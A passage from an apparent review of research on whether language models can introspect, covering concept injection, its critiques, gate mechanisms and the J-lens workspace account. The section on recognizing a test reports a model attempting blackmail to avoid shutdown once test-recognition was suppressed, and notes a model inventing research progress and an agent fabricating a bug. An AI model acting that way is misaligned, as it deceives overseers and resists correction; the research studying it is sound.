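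Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent and report an injected thought before naming the right concept. In 100 trials without an injection, neither model reported an injected thought. With that sample size, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3%.

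Lindsey also checked for simpler explanations. The same injections didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which is evidence against steering making the model say "yes" to anything. The model also still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This suggests that it wasn't claiming to detect a thought just so it could talk about an injected concept such as bread.

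In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it, without asking about injected thoughts. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterward had no such effect. So Claude's answer depends partly on its activations before the word appeared, not only on whether the word fits the conversation.

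Failures were far more common than successes. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the replies incoherent. Lindsey warns that successful reports also include details that may be invented, such as descriptions of how the thought feels. Models never encounter injections in training or normal use, so the results may not apply to states that arise naturally. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition and takes no position on whether the models are conscious.

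### Detecting a change without identifying it

Naming the concept is the less impressive part of a successful report, because steering any model toward bread makes it more likely to mention bread. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something has changed but not what. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts.

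Neither model reported an injection in any of the few dozen control trials. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies, but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was.

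Three further experiments separated detection from identification.

- Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the injected word, such as "Bread", before they asked the question. This improved identification more than detection, and still caused no false alarms.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected it about as often, but for injections in later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
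- They measured when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one of the layers tested.

The second and third results suggest that the right word often appears because continued steering eventually pushes the model toward it. This casts doubt on whether the correct names in Lindsey's experiment came from introspection, though Claude may work differently.

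The study also included harder controls for a tendency to say "yes". At one setting, Qwen reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At some layers, though, it reported injections into itself more often than it agreed to any of the control claims. This is evidence of real detection at those layers, but a high rate of "yes" answers at other layers may mean little.

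### Two objections

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access and second-order computation. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own representations. A model uses its activations when it labels a review as positive, but that would not usually be called introspecting on them.

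They apply the first requirement to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who showed a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", with labels computed from the model's own activations. The model then predicted the labels of new sentences better than chance, which seemed to show that it could monitor its activations.

Singh and colleagues trained probes on the embedding layer, where the words have no context yet. These probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, so the model could have learned the labels from the sentences. To remove this possibility, the researchers fitted a direction to randomly shuffled labels. This was still a real direction in the activations, but it didn't match the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

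They found the same problem in a study in which models predicted whether their stored knowledge or a false claim in the prompt influenced them more. A probe that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did about as well as the models or better. These results remove two pieces of evidence that models can monitor their activations, but they don't prove that models can't.

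Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, make a similar criticism of Ji-An and colleagues' claim that models can control their activations. A model told to imitate sentences labeled as moral can just write a moral sentence. Aoki and colleagues had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. The models received a score from a hidden probe after each turn and were told to raise it. With the text fixed and the rule unstated, the models showed no reliable control. Their activations drifted in much the same way when the scores were random.

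Singh and colleagues' second experiment concerns concept injection, which does meet the requirement of privileged access. In Lindsey's design, every trial with an injection is also unusual, so a model could succeed just by detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but injected nothing.

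Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result but also often classified manipulated prompts as injections. At first the models could only choose between an injection and no intervention, so neither answer was fully correct for manipulated prompts. When the researchers added a third option for manipulated prompts, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

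The models' reports therefore don't specifically track edits to their activations. This is a serious problem for the claim that models are aware of being steered, but a smaller one for the claim that they detect unusual internal states. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations, and as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. Someone with a headache may not know whether dehydration or stress caused it. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude because only Anthropic has access to its activations.

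### How an injection becomes a "yes"

If two mechanisms can produce the same report, the next step is to look at the mechanism. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, mainly with Gemma3-27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model reported an injection on about 39% of trials.

First, they tested whether some concept vectors just happen to point along a direction that means "yes". Call that direction d, and let A and B be the vectors for two concepts. Then

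(A − B)·d = −(B − A)·d

so adding A − B and adding B − A push the model in opposite directions along d. At most one of them should trigger a "yes". But both did so in 23.3% of pairs made from easily detected concepts, so a single direction can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers then traced the computation with features from an approximation of the network, similar to the features used to study 36 + 59. They found two stages. Features they call gates promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of others, called evidence carriers, respond to injections in different directions. An injection activates some of the carriers, which suppress the gates and make the model less likely to say "No".

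Interventions support this account. In trials with an injection, setting the leading gates back to their normal activity cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their suppressed activity into trials without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity. Features that directly promoted "Yes" had no clear effect.

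When the researchers began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", restoring the gates had much less effect on its ability to name the concept, with accuracy falling only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and identification are largely separate.

The ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one appears after pretraining. The original Gemma model, trained only to predict text, reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and no more often in trials with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training on the preferred replies alone didn't produce it.

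Later training may also hide some of the ability. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a weaker injection strength, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a vector trained to improve the reports raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues conclude that models can detect more than they usually report. That is plausible, but the gates mattered less with the trained vector added, so the model may have relied partly on a different mechanism.

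### Finding the injected word

The circuit in Gemma resembles the anomaly detector that Singh and colleagues describe, which could detect that something is wrong and nothing more. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that also requires the model to locate the anomaly. The researchers gave three small models a prompt with ten labeled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers read its choice from the probabilities for the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't infer the answer from text it had already written, and they didn't need another model to judge the answers.

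The table shows averages over six kinds of label. Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Right word, with injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain these results, because it wouldn't help a model choose the right word. Random vectors of the same size didn't work, and neither did putting the concept's name in the text in place of the labeled word. But Zou and colleagues selected the concepts, layer and strength that worked best for each model. The results also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama named a word in 87% of the trials that had no injection.

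Zou and colleagues found that 32 attention heads in the middle layers, called gate heads, affect whether the model reports any word, while one or two router heads in a later layer affect which word it reports. To separate their roles, the researchers copied the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models chose the word from the router heads' run in 38 to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5%. When the gate heads had their normal output, the router heads couldn't fully restore the reports.

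This mechanism uses the model's own attention heads, so unlike Macar and colleagues' mechanism, it doesn't depend on an approximation of the network. Both studies find that one part of the network controls whether a model reports a change, although they describe different components in different tasks.

Other models show no such ability under less favorable conditions. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) made many kinds of changes to eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. The models were asked whether their computation had changed, and their answers separated real changes from sham ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet in the two models for which Ferrara calibrated the strength of the changes, a linear probe detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes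 succeeded almost perfectly. One model without this fine-tuning always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it tended to state lower confidence after a real change, with a score of 0.647. So a "no" from a model is weak evidence that its activations are normal, even where a "yes" would be informative.

### What depends on the definition

Researchers have shown that some models' reports depend on changes to their activations that nobody could infer from the text. In a few open models, they have also found components that help produce the reports, and editing those components changed the reports. Prompting alone couldn't have established this, because the researchers had to set the internal state themselves to know whether a report was right. However, the reports are unreliable, and they are more informative about whether or where a change occurred than about its content.

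Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition.

| Definition | Temperature reports | Detecting an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan: accurate and caused by the state | Qualify when accurate | Qualifies |
| Song and colleagues: more reliable than an outsider at the same cost | Don't qualify | Probably qualifies |
| Lindsey: accurate, grounded, internal and metacognitive | Don't qualify | Meets the first three, with indirect evidence for the fourth |
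| Singh and colleagues: privileged access and second-order computation | Don't qualify | Meets only the first |

Zou and colleagues reject the idea that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues reply to this kind of argument by describing a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation becomes too large. The rule would be accurate and would have privileged access, but it wouldn't represent the activations as its own states.

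The evidence carriers and gates look more like a large collection of such rules than like a general ability to examine one's own states. Zou and colleagues' task shows that a model can also report where a change occurred, but a second specialized mechanism could do that. Lindsey's results also support this view. Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts best when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through the network, while its judgments about whether it had intended a word depended most on a layer just past the middle. Lindsey therefore thinks the simplest explanation is that there are several narrow mechanisms.

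A model with a more general ability to report its internal states should use the same components to answer different questions about one state. Researchers could inject a concept and ask the model when it appeared, whether it fits the conversation and whether it affected an answer, then check whether disabling one group of components impairs all three reports. Zou and colleagues have so far tested their gate heads only on the task with ten words. They propose testing next whether the same heads contribute when a model uses its own words to report a change, or reports one without being asked.

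## Which internal contents a model can put into words

The concept injection experiments suggest that models have several narrow mechanisms for reporting internal changes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) propose a more general account. They argue that a model can report only a small part of what it represents, and that it relies on the same part when it reasons without writing out its steps. If they are right, researchers could predict which questions about a model's internal states prompting can answer.

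In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." Its reply only counted to five. When they translated its activations into lists of words, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which fit the progress of the count, as well as "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness". The last three could echo the prompt's mention of introspection, but that is a less likely explanation for "halfway" and "done".

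### How the Jacobian lens works

The researchers made these lists with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

Take an activation h at one layer and one position t. If a researcher changes h very slightly, the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones also change slightly. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with an entry for each pair of a number in h and a number in the final vector. Gurnee and colleagues computed it over 1,000 texts and took the average:

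J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here t′ is the same position as t or any later one. They then used J to translate an activation into words:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix that the network normally applies after its last layer to give every token a score. The function norm is the network's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers read the tokens with the highest probabilities.

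Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect in one text. Suppose a small push in one direction changes the score of "spider" by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 in three texts. The average is 0.1, so the lens links that direction to "spider". If another direction changes the score by 0.3 in one text and −0.3 in another, the average is zero and the lens doesn't link it to "spider", although it affects the score in both texts.

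An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to h, as if every layer encoded words the way the final layer does. Its results agree with those of the J-lens in late layers but are often meaningless fragments in earlier ones.

### A small part of each activation

The J-lens gives one direction per token at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so some combination of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many they combine. The J-space is the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the vector in this set closest to that activation.

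The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations. Its words are informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers the words are mostly noise, and in later layers they show the next token. About 25 directions are typically active at once, but many of them relate to the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time, and one or two at any single layer.

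Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of consciousness. In this theory, most of the brain's specialized processes run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared, limited-capacity channel that many processes can read. The researchers claim only that the J-space has a similar function, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

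### Swapping soccer for rugby

In a test of verbal report, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens list. After the direction for "Soccer" was replaced with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

One test of silent reasoning used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in those layers changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

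To test whether the J-space has a special role, they also built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations as in the concept injection experiments. They split each vector into its J-space part and the rest, then repeated the swaps with each part. The first column of results shows how often the new item was among the model's five most probable answers, and the second shows how often the expected new answer became the most probable.

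| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Questions with a hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part had by far the larger effect, although it accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vectors' variance in the naming test and roughly 10 to 15% in the reasoning test.

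A third set of experiments tested whether the model could control what was in its J-space. Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the lists. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. But mentioning a topic put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, so much of this apparent control may be a reaction to the word itself.

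In a better test, the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens list, while the output of a programming-language probe that excluded the J-space hardly changed. The probe's output did change when the code really was Python. The instruction had changed what the model was ready to say about the code, but not the rest of its representation of it.

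The researchers also tested whether many processes can use the same content. Swapping "France" for "China" in the model's internal representations changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them may not match the directions for number words.

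### What continues without the J-space

Some tasks use information without using its J-space form. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-space form of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

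An experiment on line length gave a similar result. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model must track the length of each line. When Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lists as it read the passage. It answered 46, and the same edit changed the answer to 65.

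They then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero. Performance on summarizing, translation and writing sonnets fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and judging whether sentences are acceptable were almost unaffected. Performance on math problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read intermediate results from its own text.

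Suppressing a smaller range of layers also made models' descriptions of their own experience more mechanical, though still fluent. The same happened when they described what another person was feeling, so vivid language about experience isn't specific to models' reports about themselves.

### What a question can reach

On this account, a model can answer questions about conclusions and plans in its J-space, such as "spider" or the rhyme it has chosen for the end of a line, but it can't directly describe the automatic processing that produces grammatical text or line breaks.

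However, asking can change what is in the J-space, so a correct answer to a question about an internal state may describe a state that the question created. The answer "46" shows that the model can work out and report a line's length, but not that the number was available for report while the model was writing. Gurnee and colleagues found the same with parts of speech. The model chose an adjective when predicting the next word, but "adjective" appeared in the lists only when they asked what part of speech would come next.

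The account may also explain why a model can report intermediate results but not how it got them. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lists showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. The process that adds 4 and 17 may stay outside the J-space. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, connect this idea to the earlier finding that Claude misdescribes how it adds, but they caution that the link isn't yet well documented (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026).

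However, a model can sometimes answer a question using information outside the J-space. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model still correctly answered "Yes" when asked whether the passage changed language partway through. It could also still judge whether a sentence was acceptable when the J-space was suppressed. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks need the J-space, which limits how much an examiner who has only prompts can learn from their account.

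A model may also fail to mention something it could report. In one safety test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Words including "fake" and "injection" appeared in the J-lens lists, but the model ignored the results in its reply and described research progress it had invented.

### Choosing contents by their tendency to be spoken

These experiments risk circularity because the lens selects directions by their effect on what a model says. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some connection between those directions and verbal report follows from the method.

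The problem is clearest in their version of concept injection. They added the J-lens direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, and they wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected a thought. The model then usually named the right concept. But they had chosen a direction that makes "lightning" more likely later in a text, so this is weak evidence that the model examined its own state. The 0% in the table has a similar weakness, because holding fixed the directions that lead a model to say "Rugby" could prevent that answer no matter what process would have produced it.

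The reasoning experiments are less circular. The lens selects the direction for "spider" because it promotes the word "spider", but the model might not use that direction to work out a number of legs. The direction might also contain some of the answer, "8". To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the hidden step with swaps of the answer, and found that swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network. The Spanish passage is also good evidence, because the same swap changed some uses of the information and left others intact.

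They also tested whether training a model to say something when asked changes what it does when it isn't asked, as it should if the model reasons with the contents it is ready to express. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which drew on ethical principles. In a later test without interruptions, the model had to summarize work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

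For *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic invited outside researchers to assess the work. In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study AI consciousness raise a further worry about selection. Gurnee and colleagues found that later parts of the network respond unusually strongly to J-lens directions, and took this as a sign that the J-space broadcasts information. Butlin and colleagues point out that a lens designed to find directions with large effects on later words would tend to find influential directions anyway.

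### A workspace or a collection of contents

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they consider the evidence for it strong. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the network. They consider the evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace in the traditional sense, connecting many specialized modules. They note that Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that the rest of the network consists of such modules.

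If reportable contents share one mechanism, success on one kind of prompted self-report is some evidence about others, but if each has its own, researchers have to test every kind separately. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that specialize in copying J-space contents between positions. Switching off these heads, 1% of those in the relevant layers, reduced correct reports of injected concepts from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads caused no drop. Switching off the specialized heads also changed descriptions of experience about a third as much as suppressing the J-space did. This is evidence for at least one shared mechanism.

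Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They think a conscious machine needs to make selected information available throughout the system and to monitor itself, and that the J-space meets the first condition and shows early signs of the second. As one sign of self-monitoring, they cite cases where Sonnet 4.5 was told not to think about something, but the forbidden concept appeared in its J-space anyway, along with "damn" and words for failure. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious because the instruction itself might have triggered these words.

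Dehaene and Naccache also describe important differences from the brain. A transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass through its layers, and Claude has no body or lasting memory of events. Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues responded by blending the input vectors of two country names. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network it settled near one country or the other. This measurement doesn't require the lens, so it is independent evidence that this point in the network is important.

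### Recognizing a test

The J-lens can also suggest why a model behaves well in a test. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down. It also learns that the executive is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. As the model read the emails, before it wrote anything, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists, along with "leverage" and "threat".

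The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words related to tests and fiction, the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%). Recognizing the test therefore probably contributed to its earlier good conduct.

The model still refused in most of the edited runs, often on ethical grounds, so its good behavior doesn't depend entirely on recognizing a possible test. The edit also removed directions for words such as "experiment" and "testing", which have other uses. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would show how much of the effect came from general disruption. Still, a perfect record on a test that a model recognizes is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

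The researchers found signs of the same recognition in many other tests of Opus 4.6. They compared the J-lens probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of unrelated words. The resulting score was higher in 12 of 16 sets of evaluation transcripts than in real coding sessions. Rewriting test prompts to resemble real use lowered the average score in all 11 sets they tried.

### Single words and open models

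The J-lens can show only concepts that have their own token. It shows "black" in the blackmail scenario, because "blackmail" is more than one token, and "phot" for "photosynthesis". A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate. If "threat" and "shutdown" appear together, a reader has to guess whether the model is making a threat or facing one. Gurnee and colleagues developed extensions for longer words and phrases, but these need more computation, and one of them sometimes shows the final answer too early.

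Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in the invited commentaries that the core claims also hold in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and regards the J-lens as an approximate way to read it. He expects the J-lens to help suggest hypotheses, but also to miss important contents and produce many false positives. He is less convinced by some of the detailed claims, which may not apply to other models.

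In November 2026, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues compared the lens with ordinary probes in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*. They had two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reason about how to reach a goal on a grid. At many points, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose up, down, left or right. They then trained probes to predict that choice from the activation at the cutoff point.

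They also measured what they call loudness, the logarithm of the total probability that the J-lens assigns to a set of direction words. Probes worked better at louder positions. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions had a balanced accuracy of 0.751 at the loudest positions and 0.655 at random ones, where chance is 0.25. In Qwen the figures were 0.432 and 0.347. The trend remained when the researchers excluded direction words in the text and the tokens next to them, so the probes weren't just detecting words such as "left".

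But the J-lens was poor at identifying the direction itself. When Dimofte and colleagues took whichever of the four actions it ranked highest, balanced accuracy was only 0.266 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.332 in Qwen at the layers with the strongest signal. The lens showed where the model was processing information about direction, but a probe was much better at predicting which direction the model would choose.

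This is a problem for using the J-lens to mark the limits of what a model can report. The probes were predicting an answer that the model gave when asked, yet the J-lens often didn't rank the right word highest. The model may have worked out part of the answer after the researchers cut its reasoning short, and the J-space might represent the direction through words other than the four actions. Still, a word's absence from the top of a J-lens list is not good evidence that the model couldn't give that word when asked.
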